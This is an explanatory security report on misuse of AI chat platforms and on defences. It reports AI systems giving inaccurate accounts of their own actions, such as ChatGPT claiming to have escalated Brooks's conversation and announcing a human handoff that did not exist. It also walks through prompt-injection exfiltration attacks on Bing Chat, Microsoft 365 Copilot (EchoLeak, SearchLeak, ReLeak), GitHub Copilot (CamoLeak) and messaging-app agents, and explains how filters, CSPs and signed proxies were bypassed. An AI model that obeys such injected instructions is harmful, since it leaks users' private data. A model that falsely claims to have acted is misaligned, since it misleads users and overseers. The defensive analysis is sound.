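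The platform could use its model for part of the review by asking it, before publishing any chat that contains a command, whether the command is safe to follow. Kaspersky put a similar question to ChatGPT about the malicious Atlas instructions and got a reply that they weren't safe. Some scams would get through and some harmless developer chats would be held up, but the check takes little compute. For custom GPTs, a reviewer should also open a conversation, since the first reply from "Plus 5.6" was enough to reveal the deception. Approval should lapse whenever the builder changes the bot's instructions.

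OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict publishing from business accounts. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, links from a business workspace open only for members of that workspace. Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers can't create public links to chats. These rules protect the customers' own data, but a scammer can avoid them by using a personal account.

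### Limits on links and commands

The LLMShare page, the July artifact and "Plus 5.6" could do little harm until the visitor left for another site. Anthropic has already blocked the other route, which is to steal data through the page itself. Pluto tried five ways of sending data from an artifact to an outside server, and the browser stopped all of them, so a fake login form would have nowhere to send the password. Anthropic also won't create a public link for an artifact that connects to other websites. Neither restriction limits ordinary links, so visitors to the July artifact could still click through to the malware.

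The platform could interrupt that click with a screen, drawn by its own software, that shows the full destination and states that the company doesn't run it. This would be especially useful against a false notice, because a visitor who thinks they are dealing with OpenAI or Anthropic would learn otherwise before the link opens. Research on browsers has found that people do click through warnings, so the screen should appear only on strangers' pages. A stricter platform could disable links on pages from new accounts, but that would also break honest pages that cite sources or link to a shop.

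Limits on links wouldn't have affected the "Apple Support" chats, because the visitor stayed on claude.ai and the command itself fetched the malware. For shared chats, the platform has to restrict the commands, and it could do this by leaving out the copy button and placing a warning beside any command that downloads and runs a program. Developers who share such commands for good reasons would find this annoying but could still type them.

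### Keeping pages out of search results

Maharaj reports that, in Push Security's own data, people reach four out of five ClickFix attacks through search rather than email. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep shared chats out of ordinary search results, mainly to protect privacy. In 2025 OpenAI removed an option that made chats discoverable, after Fast Company found more than 4,500 of them in Google, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* states that every shared chat carries a "noindex" instruction, which asks search engines to leave it out. Pluto found a similar instruction on artifacts that paying customers share, but artifacts published from free accounts can appear in search results, as the publishing screen warns.

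OpenAI had already withdrawn its option when the ChatGPT conversation about disk space ranked near the top of Google in December 2025, so removing the option was not enough to keep shared chats out of search results. A noindex instruction has no effect on ads, and ads brought visitors to all the 2026 campaigns described here. The search companies could close this gap more easily than the AI companies. Trend Micro asks Google to verify advertisers more strictly when their ads lead to shared conversations.

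### Reporting and removal

According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, anyone can report a shared chat without signing in, which matters because many victims will have arrived from a search without an account. OpenAI also accepts reports about custom GPTs. Anthropic's help page on artifacts explains how to report an unexpected email invitation, but the July victims came from a search engine and had no invitation to report. After Trend Micro contacted Anthropic about the Claude chats, Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the conversations and began work on further measures against abuse of the feature.

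Quick removal matters because these campaigns often last only hours or days, but even publicity doesn't guarantee it. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* reports that the malicious ChatGPT conversation from December was still in Google's results at least half a day after Huntress published its findings.

Deleting one page also leaves the rest of the operation intact. Huntress kept seeing incidents from the July campaign's download domain through August, after Anthropic had removed the artifact. So when a platform confirms a scam, it should search all other user-published content for the same outgoing address or command, and block both in anything new.

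## Catching false statements the model makes about the platform

A chatbot can produce a false notice even when no scammer is involved. For example, a user asks it to report a problem, and it replies that the report has gone through, although it had no way to send one. Filters that look for alerts planted by outsiders miss these notices because the model's input contains nothing suspicious.

### Reports that nobody received

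In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, spent about three weeks and 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. When he realised that he hadn't, he asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), part of Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, ChatGPT also told him that his distressed language had automatically set off a moderation flag and that it had manually set off another. When Brooks asked it to prove that it was reporting itself, ChatGPT gave him a status report that named the teams that would review the session and classed it as a "high-severity incident".

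ChatGPT had sent nothing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had spent four years at the company, read the whole conversation and published an analysis that October. He knew that ChatGPT had lacked this ability, but its messages were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had since added it. He asked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, Fortune). If a former employee had to ask the company, an ordinary user has little chance of working out the answer from the chat.

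The transcript and OpenAI's confirmation make this the best-documented case of its kind. But it can't show how often ChatGPT makes such claims, because Brooks's conversation was extraordinarily long and he kept pressing for reassurance.

Brooks also made a real report by emailing OpenAI's support address. According to the complaint, he had to write several times before a person replied. Adler found most of the support team's answers generic, including advice on personalisation settings. A user who trusted ChatGPT's confirmation might never have written to OpenAI. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress, but did not mention the false reports.

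### Announcing a human who wasn't there

A more serious case concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old American who died by suicide in July 2025. Early that month, when he was in distress, ChatGPT told him it was "letting a human take over from here", meaning someone trained to help. He asked whether it could really do that. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't, and that the message "pops up automatically" when a conversation becomes serious. A CNN report carried by the station KTVZ describes this exchange and a similar promise in his last conversation. In that conversation, a crisis line number appeared only after he sent another message.

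His parents are suing OpenAI, and their complaint alleges that ChatGPT doesn't appear to offer any such transfer. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a summary of the case by the law firm McGuireWoods, lists the false "handoff to a human" among the ways the parents say the product's design contributed to his death. Their suit and Brooks's are both in a coordinated proceeding in California, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiffs. The claims about OpenAI's responsibility are still allegations.

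It is unclear whether the model wrote the message or a safety feature inserted prepared text. ChatGPT's explanation implied the latter, but that is poor evidence, since it was another statement by the model about the platform. The source matters for preventing a repeat, because training the model would not remove a false sentence from a script. A message displayed by the company's software can also be false if the process behind it is faulty. In either case, the application should not have displayed the message unless a person was actually joining the conversation.

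### Invented policy

A company's support bot can also misstate the company's rules. In April 2025 customers of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that switching computers logged them out. When some of them asked why, the support bot replied by email that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy, but the explanation was easy to believe because the logouts were real. Customers announced online that they were cancelling. One of the company's founders then apologised and explained that the answer had come from a bot.

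A mistake by Air Canada's chatbot led to a legal ruling. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the bot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused. The bot's answer had linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

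The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as suggesting that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The bot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. Air Canada was still liable despite the link to the correct policy, because Rivers saw no reason why customers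 should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, or have to check one against the other. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The ruling is well known but narrow. As a small-claims decision, it does not bind other courts, and Air Canada weakened its case by failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the bot used AI. Rivers also did not have to decide whether a notice such as "this chatbot can make mistakes" would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable. A company could argue that it would, but that argument would be awkward for a bot meant to answer customers' questions.

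The reasoning still applies well to language models because it didn't depend on how the bot produced its answer. A builder should assume that the company will be held responsible for what its bot tells customers about refunds, deadlines or reports, and should not count on a link to the correct page as a defence.

### Wrong addresses and phone numbers

People also ask assistants where to log in. In July 2025 the security company Netcraft reported that it had asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands. The answers contained 131 different hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies the site. About a third did not belong to the brand. Most of those were unregistered, parked or inactive, so a scammer could have claimed some of them and waited for visitors. Another 5% of the total belonged to unrelated businesses.

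The share of users who would have received a wrong address may be lower than a third, because Netcraft counted each hostname once and a model might give the correct one far more often than any of the wrong ones. The models are also several generations old, and an assistant that searches the web before answering has less need to guess. But a search can also lead the assistant to a scammer's page. Netcraft saw Perplexity, an AI search engine, recommend a fake Wells Fargo login page.

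A wrong phone number is probably harder to notice, because it contains no name to compare with the brand's, and whoever answers can claim to be the company.

### Why the model writes such things

A language model's training text includes support emails, ticket confirmations and policy pages. From these, the model learns that a request to report something usually leads to a reply confirming that the report has gone through, and that such replies mention teams, priorities and next steps.

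The model can send a real report only if the application gives it a *tool*, a function that the model can ask the application's software to run. The model writes a request, the software carries it out, and the result comes back as a new message in the conversation. Without such a tool, nothing happens outside the conversation, but the model can still write the sentence that would normally follow a successful result.

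In 2024, ChatGPT appeared to start a conversation by asking a user about their first week at high school. When the user asked whether it had messaged first, it replied "Yes, I did!", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT 'Coming Alive' Fears* (2024). OpenAI blamed a bug, which ChatGPT's answer had wrongly described as something it chose to do.

Asking the model for proof can make matters worse. When Brooks asked for evidence, ChatGPT could only produce more text, and the extra detail made its false story more persuasive. A tendency to please the user may have contributed. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on a Brooks conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, and they flagged over 85% of those messages for unwavering agreement. A model that agrees this readily will probably also tell a distressed user that help is on the way. The results are consistent with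 this explanation but don't establish it, because the classifiers didn't measure false claims about the platform.

### Training the model to admit its limits

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that cover such claims. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec contained the rule "Do not lie". An update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The new heading fits the problem better because a lie normally requires the speaker to know that a statement is false, and a model that cannot see the reporting system may have no information either way.

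Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to set out how it wants its models to think and behave. In it, the company asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, as a good professional would be. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic calls honesty "a core aspect of human ethics" and adds that Claude's influence on society gives it further reasons to be honest.

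Training applies everywhere the model runs, including in products whose builders never thought about false confirmations. But models don't always follow such rules. In March 2026 OpenAI published tests of how well its models follow the spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe the tests as covering honesty among many other subjects. A builder needs to know how often the model makes this particular kind of false claim in the builder's own product, and a general honesty score can't show that.

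### Telling the model what it can do

The builder knows which tools the application provides and can list them in the instructions the model reads before each conversation. If the assistant has no reporting tool, the builder could add that it cannot contact staff, open a support ticket or transfer the user to a person, and name the menu item that does these things.

This takes almost no effort, and every builder should do it. The wording needs care, however, because the model could also be wrong if it tells Brooks that nobody at OpenAI will ever see the conversation. Companies run automatic checks that the model can't observe. In an accurate reply, the assistant would say that it can't send a report, doesn't know whether anyone will review the chat, and can explain where to find the reporting form.

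The company also has to update the list whenever the product changes. If it adds a reporting tool and forgets to update the instructions, the assistant will tell users they can't do something they can. The model may also stop following the instructions during a long conversation. Nolan writes that OpenAI has acknowledged its safety features can weaken as chats grow longer. A user like Brooks most needs an honest answer in those long chats.

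### Letting only software issue receipts

A more dependable approach is to have the application's server, rather than the model, confirm that a report was received. The server can issue a receipt when it stores the report, and the interface can display the receipt outside the model's answer. The model can still falsely say that a report was filed, but the user can check for a receipt.

Suppose a user types "Report this conversation to your safety team." The model calls a tool, and the application displays a form. The form shows which messages the report will include and lets the user remove any of them. The user presses a button to send the report. The model should not be able to press the button, because the conversation may contain private material and because hidden instructions in a web page could otherwise trigger reports.

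Before sending, the application creates a reference number. The server stores the report under that number and returns a confirmation. If the connection fails halfway, the application can use the number to find out whether the report arrived, and a second attempt won't create a duplicate. The display at each stage depends on the server's record:

| What the server's record shows | What the application displays | What the model may add |
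|---|---|---|
| No report yet | The form, marked "Not sent" | The form is ready to check |
| The report is stored | "Report received", with the time, the reference number and a link to the user's list of reports | The receipt is in that list |
| The server refused the report | "Report not sent", with a button to try again | Another way to contact the company |
| The connection failed and the outcome is unknown | "We are checking whether your report arrived" | Nothing about the outcome |
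| An employee has opened the report | "A reviewer has opened your report" | The same status, if the user asks |

The wording should claim only what the record shows. "Report received" is true once the server has stored the report, but "Our team is reviewing your report" is not true until someone has opened it. A company that sends the second message automatically is issuing its own false notice, which users have even less chance of detecting than one from the model.

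The list of reports should be on a page that the user opens from the menu and that model output can't change. ChatGPT could have invented a reference number for Brooks as easily as it invented a severity level. He would have seen on such a page that his list was empty.

The application can also check the model's statements against the server's records. If an answer contains a claim that the conversation was escalated but the server has no matching report, the application can add the line "No report has been sent from this chat" below the answer. Detecting such claims by their wording will sometimes flag text that isn't about the current chat, such as a short story about a call centre that the user asked for. These errors do little harm because the added line is still true.

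### Where a receipt isn't enough

Transfers to a person need stricter timing than reports. The application should announce that someone has joined only after they have accepted the conversation. For a user in crisis, it should display the number of a real crisis line without waiting for a transfer to succeed. A false promise of help may be worse than no promise, because the user may stop looking for help elsewhere.

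Receipts can't prevent invented policy, because the server has no event to record when a model states a policy. In a support chat, the software can instead display the relevant passage from the company's current policy next to the model's explanation. Moffatt would have seen the rule against applying after travel beside the answer that contradicted it. If the software finds no relevant passage, the bot should pass the question to an employee. This would have caught Cursor's device limit, though it would also give the support team more work and slow down answers to some simple questions.

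The software can also insert the company's own login address and phone number from a short list that an employee maintains. An assistant that answers questions about every bank and airline would need a large directory instead, and an outdated entry would send people to the wrong place with the company's apparent approval.

### Testing for false claims

A reviewer can test for these failures without attack material by asking the assistant to do things that only the platform can do, such as reporting a conversation, cancelling a subscription or fetching a human, and comparing its answers with the server's records. Each request needs several attempts, including some late in a long conversation and some followed by "Are you sure?" or "Prove it", because Brooks received his most elaborate false report after asking for proof.

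The reviewer should repeat the test with the tools working, removed and returning errors. A model that behaves well when it has no reporting tool may claim success when a tool has failed. The tests should also include requests that succeed, because an assistant that always denies having acted would avoid false confirmations but leave users unsure whether their reports had arrived.

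## How displaying an image can send private data to an attacker

Unlike a false notice, an image in an answer can do harm before the user reads anything, because displaying it can send private data to an attacker. Security researchers call this kind of leak *exfiltration*.

### The leak step by step

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the leak with a generic example. An attacker uses indirect prompt injection, for example through a web page, to make the model write a web address that begins with the attacker's server and ends with private data, such as the user's email address or a document title. If the model writes this as an image address, the renderer adds the image to the answer and the browser requests it from the attacker's server, which receives the whole address. Web servers commonly log requested addresses, so the attacker can read the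 private data in the log.

The attacker gets the private text without breaking into anything, because the request for the image carries the text to the attacker's server. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, since encryption protects the request from eavesdroppers and the attacker is the recipient. The text leaks even if the server has no image to send back.

The leak needs no click because browsers load images automatically. Marketers have long used this behaviour to find out who opened an email, which is why many mail programs can block images from outside servers. The marketer writes the image's address in advance, so loading the image reveals little more than that someone opened the message. But an assistant's model writes the address after reading the user's data, and can include information in it that the attacker never knew.

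The user may see an ordinary picture, a broken image or nothing unusual. The answer's visible text need not mention anything private.

The leak requires a model that reads text from outsiders, has access to private data and can make software request a web address. The first two abilities are much of what makes an assistant useful at work, so companies have mostly tried to restrict the requests.

### The first reports and fixes

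The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration against the assistant that Microsoft then offered alongside its search engine. Rehberger planted instructions in a web page and chatted with Bing Chat about the page. The assistant began following the instructions immediately but added the image only after two more turns of conversation, when a user would have little reason to connect it with the page. An attacker could have put the same instructions in a comment or an advertisement, so even an honest site could have exposed its visitors.

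Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw. The original attack no longer worked. Bing Chat now had a *Content Security Policy* (CSP), a website's list of the addresses from which the browser may load images and other resources. The policy still permitted four Bing addresses, because Bing Chat needed to display the pictures it created for users.

Rehberger had also reported the flaw in ChatGPT that spring, but OpenAI still had not fixed it when Microsoft released its own fix. In December 2023 OpenAI began checking image addresses before ChatGPT displayed them, although Rehberger found that small leaks remained possible.

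After these changes, attackers could no longer point an image at any server they chose, so the later attacks on Microsoft's and GitHub's assistants depended on finding an exception.

### EchoLeak: a missed form of Markdown and a helpful Microsoft service

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, answers questions by searching a person's emails, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found that an email from any outsider could make Copilot leak this data. Ravia (2025) describes how the team got past Microsoft's protections in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

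A classifier was supposed to keep injected instructions away from the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the person receiving the email, without mentioning AI. The email was long and covered several everyday workplace subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. When the user later asked about one of those subjects, Copilot read the email together with the user's own documents.

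In the email, the attacker asked for the most sensitive information available, so they didn't have to know what the user's files contained. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation leads the model to use data from inside it.

Copilot also had a filter that removed external links and images from its answers. The filter recognised the usual Markdown form, in which the address directly follows the label, but missed another form, in which the label refers to an address elsewhere in the text. The renderer still turned this second form into a working image. A filter that runs before the parser has to handle every notation the parser accepts, while a check on the finished HTML has far fewer forms to handle.

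The CSP then stopped the browser from contacting the researchers' server, so they searched the permitted addresses for a service that would fetch other addresses on request. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, worked only if the user accepted an invitation, but one in Teams did not require this. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the request, including the private text, to the researchers' server.

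*EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack by Reddy and Gujral (2025), reports that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken image or link. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the answer didn't reveal the source of the problem. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its research on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside material.

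Although the attack is called *zero-click*, the victim still had to ask Copilot a question. An ordinary question could be enough, and the victim never had to open the email.

### CamoLeak: approved addresses that still revealed something

GitHub's protection looked stronger than a list of permitted sites. GitHub displays images hosted elsewhere through a proxy called Camo, a server that fetches each image and passes it on, so the reader's browser never contacts the original host. Camo accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. A model can't forge the signature, so it can't put private text in a new address and have Camo fetch it.

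In October 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security described a way around this in GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers programmers' questions about code. Mayraz hid instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to a project. When someone asked Copilot about the proposal, Copilot read the instructions and used that person's access to look up private code. Mayraz had obtained a set of signed image addresses beforehand. The private text determined which of these images Copilot displayed, so the image requests revealed the text even though none of the addresses contained it.

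GitHub had relied on signing to prevent leaks because it stopped the model from writing new addresses, but the model could still convey information by choosing among approved ones.

By the time Mayraz published the research, GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. The fix is blunt but easy to verify, and a programming assistant loses fairly little without images.

### SearchLeak: a sanitiser that ran too late

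*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which researchers at Varonis used a link to give Copilot instructions. Copilot's search page accepts a query as part of its web address, and Copilot treated whatever the query contained as instructions from the user. Anyone who got an employee to click such a link could therefore tell Copilot what to do. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that check a site's reputation were unlikely to block it.

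In the published example, the instructions to Copilot were to find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes. Such codes often stay valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Taler writes that the attack could also have reached calendars and company files, which is plausible because Copilot searches with the user's permissions.

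To protect users from HTML in Copilot's answers, Microsoft's application wrapped it in a code block, which makes the browser show it as plain text. But the application did this only after the model had finished writing. Until then, the browser displayed each piece of the answer as it arrived and requested any image immediately, so the code block came too late to stop the request. Nalpas's advice on streamed answers addresses this mistake.

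The CSP still prevented the browser from contacting an unknown server, but it permitted Bing. When someone searches Bing for a picture by its web address, Bing's servers fetch the picture to analyse it. The browser therefore sent its request to Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. The CSP could not block that second request because a CSP controls only what the browser requests.

Security engineers call this misuse of servers by attackers *server-side request forgery*, and have known about it for more than a decade. Bing had also long been an exception. Microsoft permitted it in the 2023 fix for Bing Chat, and it was on the list for Microsoft 365 Copilot that Ravia published in 2025. After EchoLeak, a reviewer could have checked whether the service behind each address on that list fetches other addresses.

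Taler argues that the attack needed all three flaws, so fixing any one would have stopped it. Layers of protection make such attacks harder to build, but each layer must work independently.

### Why Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, the company's record of SearchLeak, rates the flaw's severity as "Critical" but gives it a base score of 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium. The "Critical" label comes from Microsoft's own scale, which is based on the worst that could happen if someone exploited the flaw. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry formula that calculates a number from the answers to a fixed set of questions about an attack.

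For SearchLeak, the formula adds a value for harm to a value for ease of attack. Microsoft's answers were that the flaw could expose a great deal of confidential data but couldn't alter data or interrupt the service, which gives 3.60 for harm. The attack works over a network, isn't complex and requires no account, but the victim has to do something:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The last factor, 0.62, represents the required click. The total is 6.43, which the system rounds up to 6.5. If the victim had to do nothing, the factor would be 0.85 and the score would be 7.5.

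That answer also explains a second disagreement, over SearchLeak's severity score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 because it judged that no user interaction was necessary. The Next Web disputes this and writes that the database shows 6.5. The confusion may arise because database entries can display the software company's score next to the database's own. Microsoft's answer, that user interaction is required, fits the published attack better because the victim has to click.

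Even if the attack had needed no click, the score would have stayed below 9, where CVSS's "critical" band begins. A flaw that only exposes data can't score above 7.5 unless the scorer decides that the harm extends beyond the flawed component. Microsoft also labelled a flaw in Copilot's HTML preview critical, although STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) gives its score as only 5.3. Rehberger describes that flaw in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. Someone who sorts Copilot's flaws by score alone would put both well down the list. The label seems a better guide than the score, because one click on a real Microsoft link is not much of an obstacle when the assistant can search a whole mailbox.

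### ReLeak: three demonstrations by researchers

Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. On 3 December 2026, the lab published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a sequel to EchoLeak. *ReLeak* presents three ways the lab discovered to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Cato AI Labs created the ReLeak attacks to look for weaknesses and develop defences, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knows of no case in which anyone used them against real victims. TechRadar's headline for *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gave a different impression by calling ReLeak a "campaign" that aims to steal data from victims.

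*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three attacks that begin with an email the victim never opens. Copilot retrieves the email when the victim asks an ordinary work question, and follows the instructions hidden inside. Only one attack uses an image. Copilot puts private text in the image's address, the browser loads the image, and Bing passes the text to the attacker's server. In another, Copilot saves a document with a link containing private data, and Microsoft's background processing later sends that data out. The third uses Copilot's ability to run code, in an environment that was supposed to have no network access. Restricting what the browser may load would not have stopped the last two.

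Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code environment on 17 September, the documents on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, roughly three months after the report. Varonis had published SearchLeak in June, after Microsoft fixed it. The two attacks may have used different Bing features, but Microsoft's earlier fix evidently hadn't stopped Bing from relaying private data.

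### Link previews in messaging apps

People also talk to AI agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, these apps can display a preview with the page's title and a thumbnail. To build the preview, the app has to request the page, which reveals as much to the server at that address as a click would.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* demonstrates such a leak with OpenClaw, an agent that people can run themselves and message through Telegram. Injected instructions lead the model to write a link whose address contains private data. Telegram requests the link to build a preview as soon as the reply arrives, so the data reaches the attacker even if the user ignores the message. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was vulnerable in its default Telegram configuration. Turning off link previews in OpenClaw's settings stopped the leak.

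An agent's developer could easily miss this problem, because the agent sends only text and the messaging app adds the preview. A filter that removes images from the model's output would leave the link in place, and the developer can't impose a CSP on someone else's app. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let developers turn off previews for particular chats, and agent developers to use that setting. Users would lose a small convenience, mostly in chats with the agent.

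| Case | Entry point | Assumption that failed | What the user had to do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Text on a web page | Images are safe to load from any server | Chat about the page | Microsoft limited images to a few addresses |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | The filter recognises every form of image, and permitted services don't relay requests | Ask Copilot about a related subject | Microsoft changed its servers |
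| CamoLeak, 2025 | Hidden text in a pull request | An address approved in advance can't reveal anything | Ask Copilot about the pull request | GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Link to Copilot's search page | The browser waits for the sanitiser, and Bing doesn't relay requests | Click the link | Microsoft changed its servers |
| ReLeak's image route, 2026 | Email | Bing doesn't relay requests | Ask Copilot an ordinary work question | Microsoft changed its servers |
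| Link previews | Any hostile text the agent reads | A link is harmless until someone clicks it | Use the agent in an app with previews on | The user or developer turns previews off |

### Demonstrations and known thefts

Researchers demonstrated every case in the table, and none of the published accounts identifies a victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which they mean that it worked on a product in everyday use. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Microsoft's record for SearchLeak lists it as not exploited, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* shows the same assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

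These statements are reassuring but not conclusive, because a victim of such a leak probably wouldn't notice it and so wouldn't report it. Microsoft is in the best position to know, since the requests in EchoLeak and SearchLeak passed through its own services, but it hasn't explained publicly how it searched for misuse. Customers can check only part of the route. Taler advises security teams to look for Copilot search links that contain HTML or instructions to put data in an image address. That could reveal an attempted SearchLeak attack, but an EchoLeak email would leave no such link.

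## Choosing what the renderer may load and link to

A builder can stop most image leaks without recognising the attack behind them. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a security blogger's guide on trackr.live, explains that an attacker can word an injection in endless ways, but an application has only a few ways to request an address, and the builder can list the servers it needs.

### No remote images

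The simplest rule is to display no images from outside servers, as Google does in Gemini. Answers then can't include product photos, maps or charts from the web, but the application can still display images it stores itself, including users' uploads and images the model generated.

Companies have tended to restrict images only after someone reported a leak. In 2024, researchers found such a flaw in GitHub's programming assistant, and GitHub responded by disabling images from untrusted domains. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier products with the same flaw.

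OpenAI offers a stricter version as an option. In the mode described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web. It reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, and it can't download files for analysis or use agent mode or deep research, its feature for long investigations. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that most users don't need the mode, but the company had begun extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, by June. Willison (2026) wrote in *5th June 2026* that it looked "really good".

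OpenAI doesn't promise that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. Connected apps can still send data out, and injected text can still distort an answer, so a false notice could appear even in a chat with no images.

A reviewer can easily detect a failure of this rule by asking for a picture from a test server and checking whether that server received a request.

### A sanitiser that checks the whole answer

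A sanitiser should keep only the elements on a short allowlist, such as paragraphs, lists and tables, and discard everything else. A list of dangerous elements fails if it misses one. GitHub (2017) describes a related attempt to stop injected HTML from capturing secrets elsewhere on a page. The engineers closed off each kind of element they knew attackers used. Cure53, a security firm GitHub had hired to look for gaps, found several other kinds, and the engineers could not close off one of them because of how Chrome handled it.

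The order of the steps matters as much as the list. At each update, the software has to parse and sanitise all the text received so far before displaying any of it, which Microsoft's application failed to do in SearchLeak. The Markdown package described in TanStack's guide *AI streaming* reparses all of the answer received so far at every update. This takes more computing as the answer grows, so the guide suggests grouping very small pieces of text into a single screen update.

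web.dev's *New to the web platform in February* lists support for a built-in sanitiser in Chrome, Edge and Firefox, but not in Safari. For browsers without one, Nalpas recommends a library such as DOMPurify. Without that fallback, Safari users may be unprotected.

Even Nalpas's sample code permits images and their addresses, so a builder who copies it still needs another control for outside servers.

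Users will report a sanitiser that is too strict, because tables collapse or formulas disappear, but one that is too loose may cause no visible problems. The reviewer should therefore search the page for elements that aren't on the allowlist, both while the answer is arriving and afterwards.

### A Content Security Policy

A content security policy (CSP) gives the browser a second set of rules, which it enforces even if the sanitiser has a bug. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft from W3C, the web's main standards body, recommends CSP as an extra layer of defence, not the first.

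The `img-src` entry controls images. According to CentralCSP's *img-src*, these include ordinary pictures, site icons, the still images shown before videos, and backgrounds set through a style sheet. If the builder leaves it out, the browser uses the general entry, `default-src`. If both are missing, images load from anywhere, so a site can have a CSP that does nothing to stop image leaks.

The following policy would suit a simple chat application that keeps its images on one server. The builder joins the entries with semicolons and sends them with the page. `'self'` means the application's own address.

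| Entry | Effect |
|---|---|
| `default-src 'none'` | Blocks every type of resource that has no entry of its own, including fonts, video and embedded pages |
| `script-src 'self'` | Runs only the application's own script files, and no code written into an answer |
| `style-src 'self'` | Applies only the application's own style sheets |
| `img-src https://pictures.chat.example` | Loads images only from the one server that the builder runs for them |
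| `connect-src 'self'` | Lets the page's code exchange data only with the application's server |
| `form-action 'self'` | Stops a form in an answer from sending what the user types to another site |
| `base-uri 'none'` | Stops injected HTML from changing where the page's shortened addresses lead |
| `frame-ancestors 'none'` | Stops other sites from displaying the application inside their own pages |

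CentralCSP's *default-src* states that the `default-src` directive has no effect on the last three entries. They are easy to forget because the directive seems to cover everything.

A strict policy will probably break something at first, such as a font that the login page loads from elsewhere. Browsers therefore offer a report-only mode, which reports violations without blocking anything, and trackr.live advises starting there. Builders may never switch to enforcement afterwards, since the application works in either mode. The reports should go to the builder's own server, because a reported address may contain the private text that someone tried to steal.

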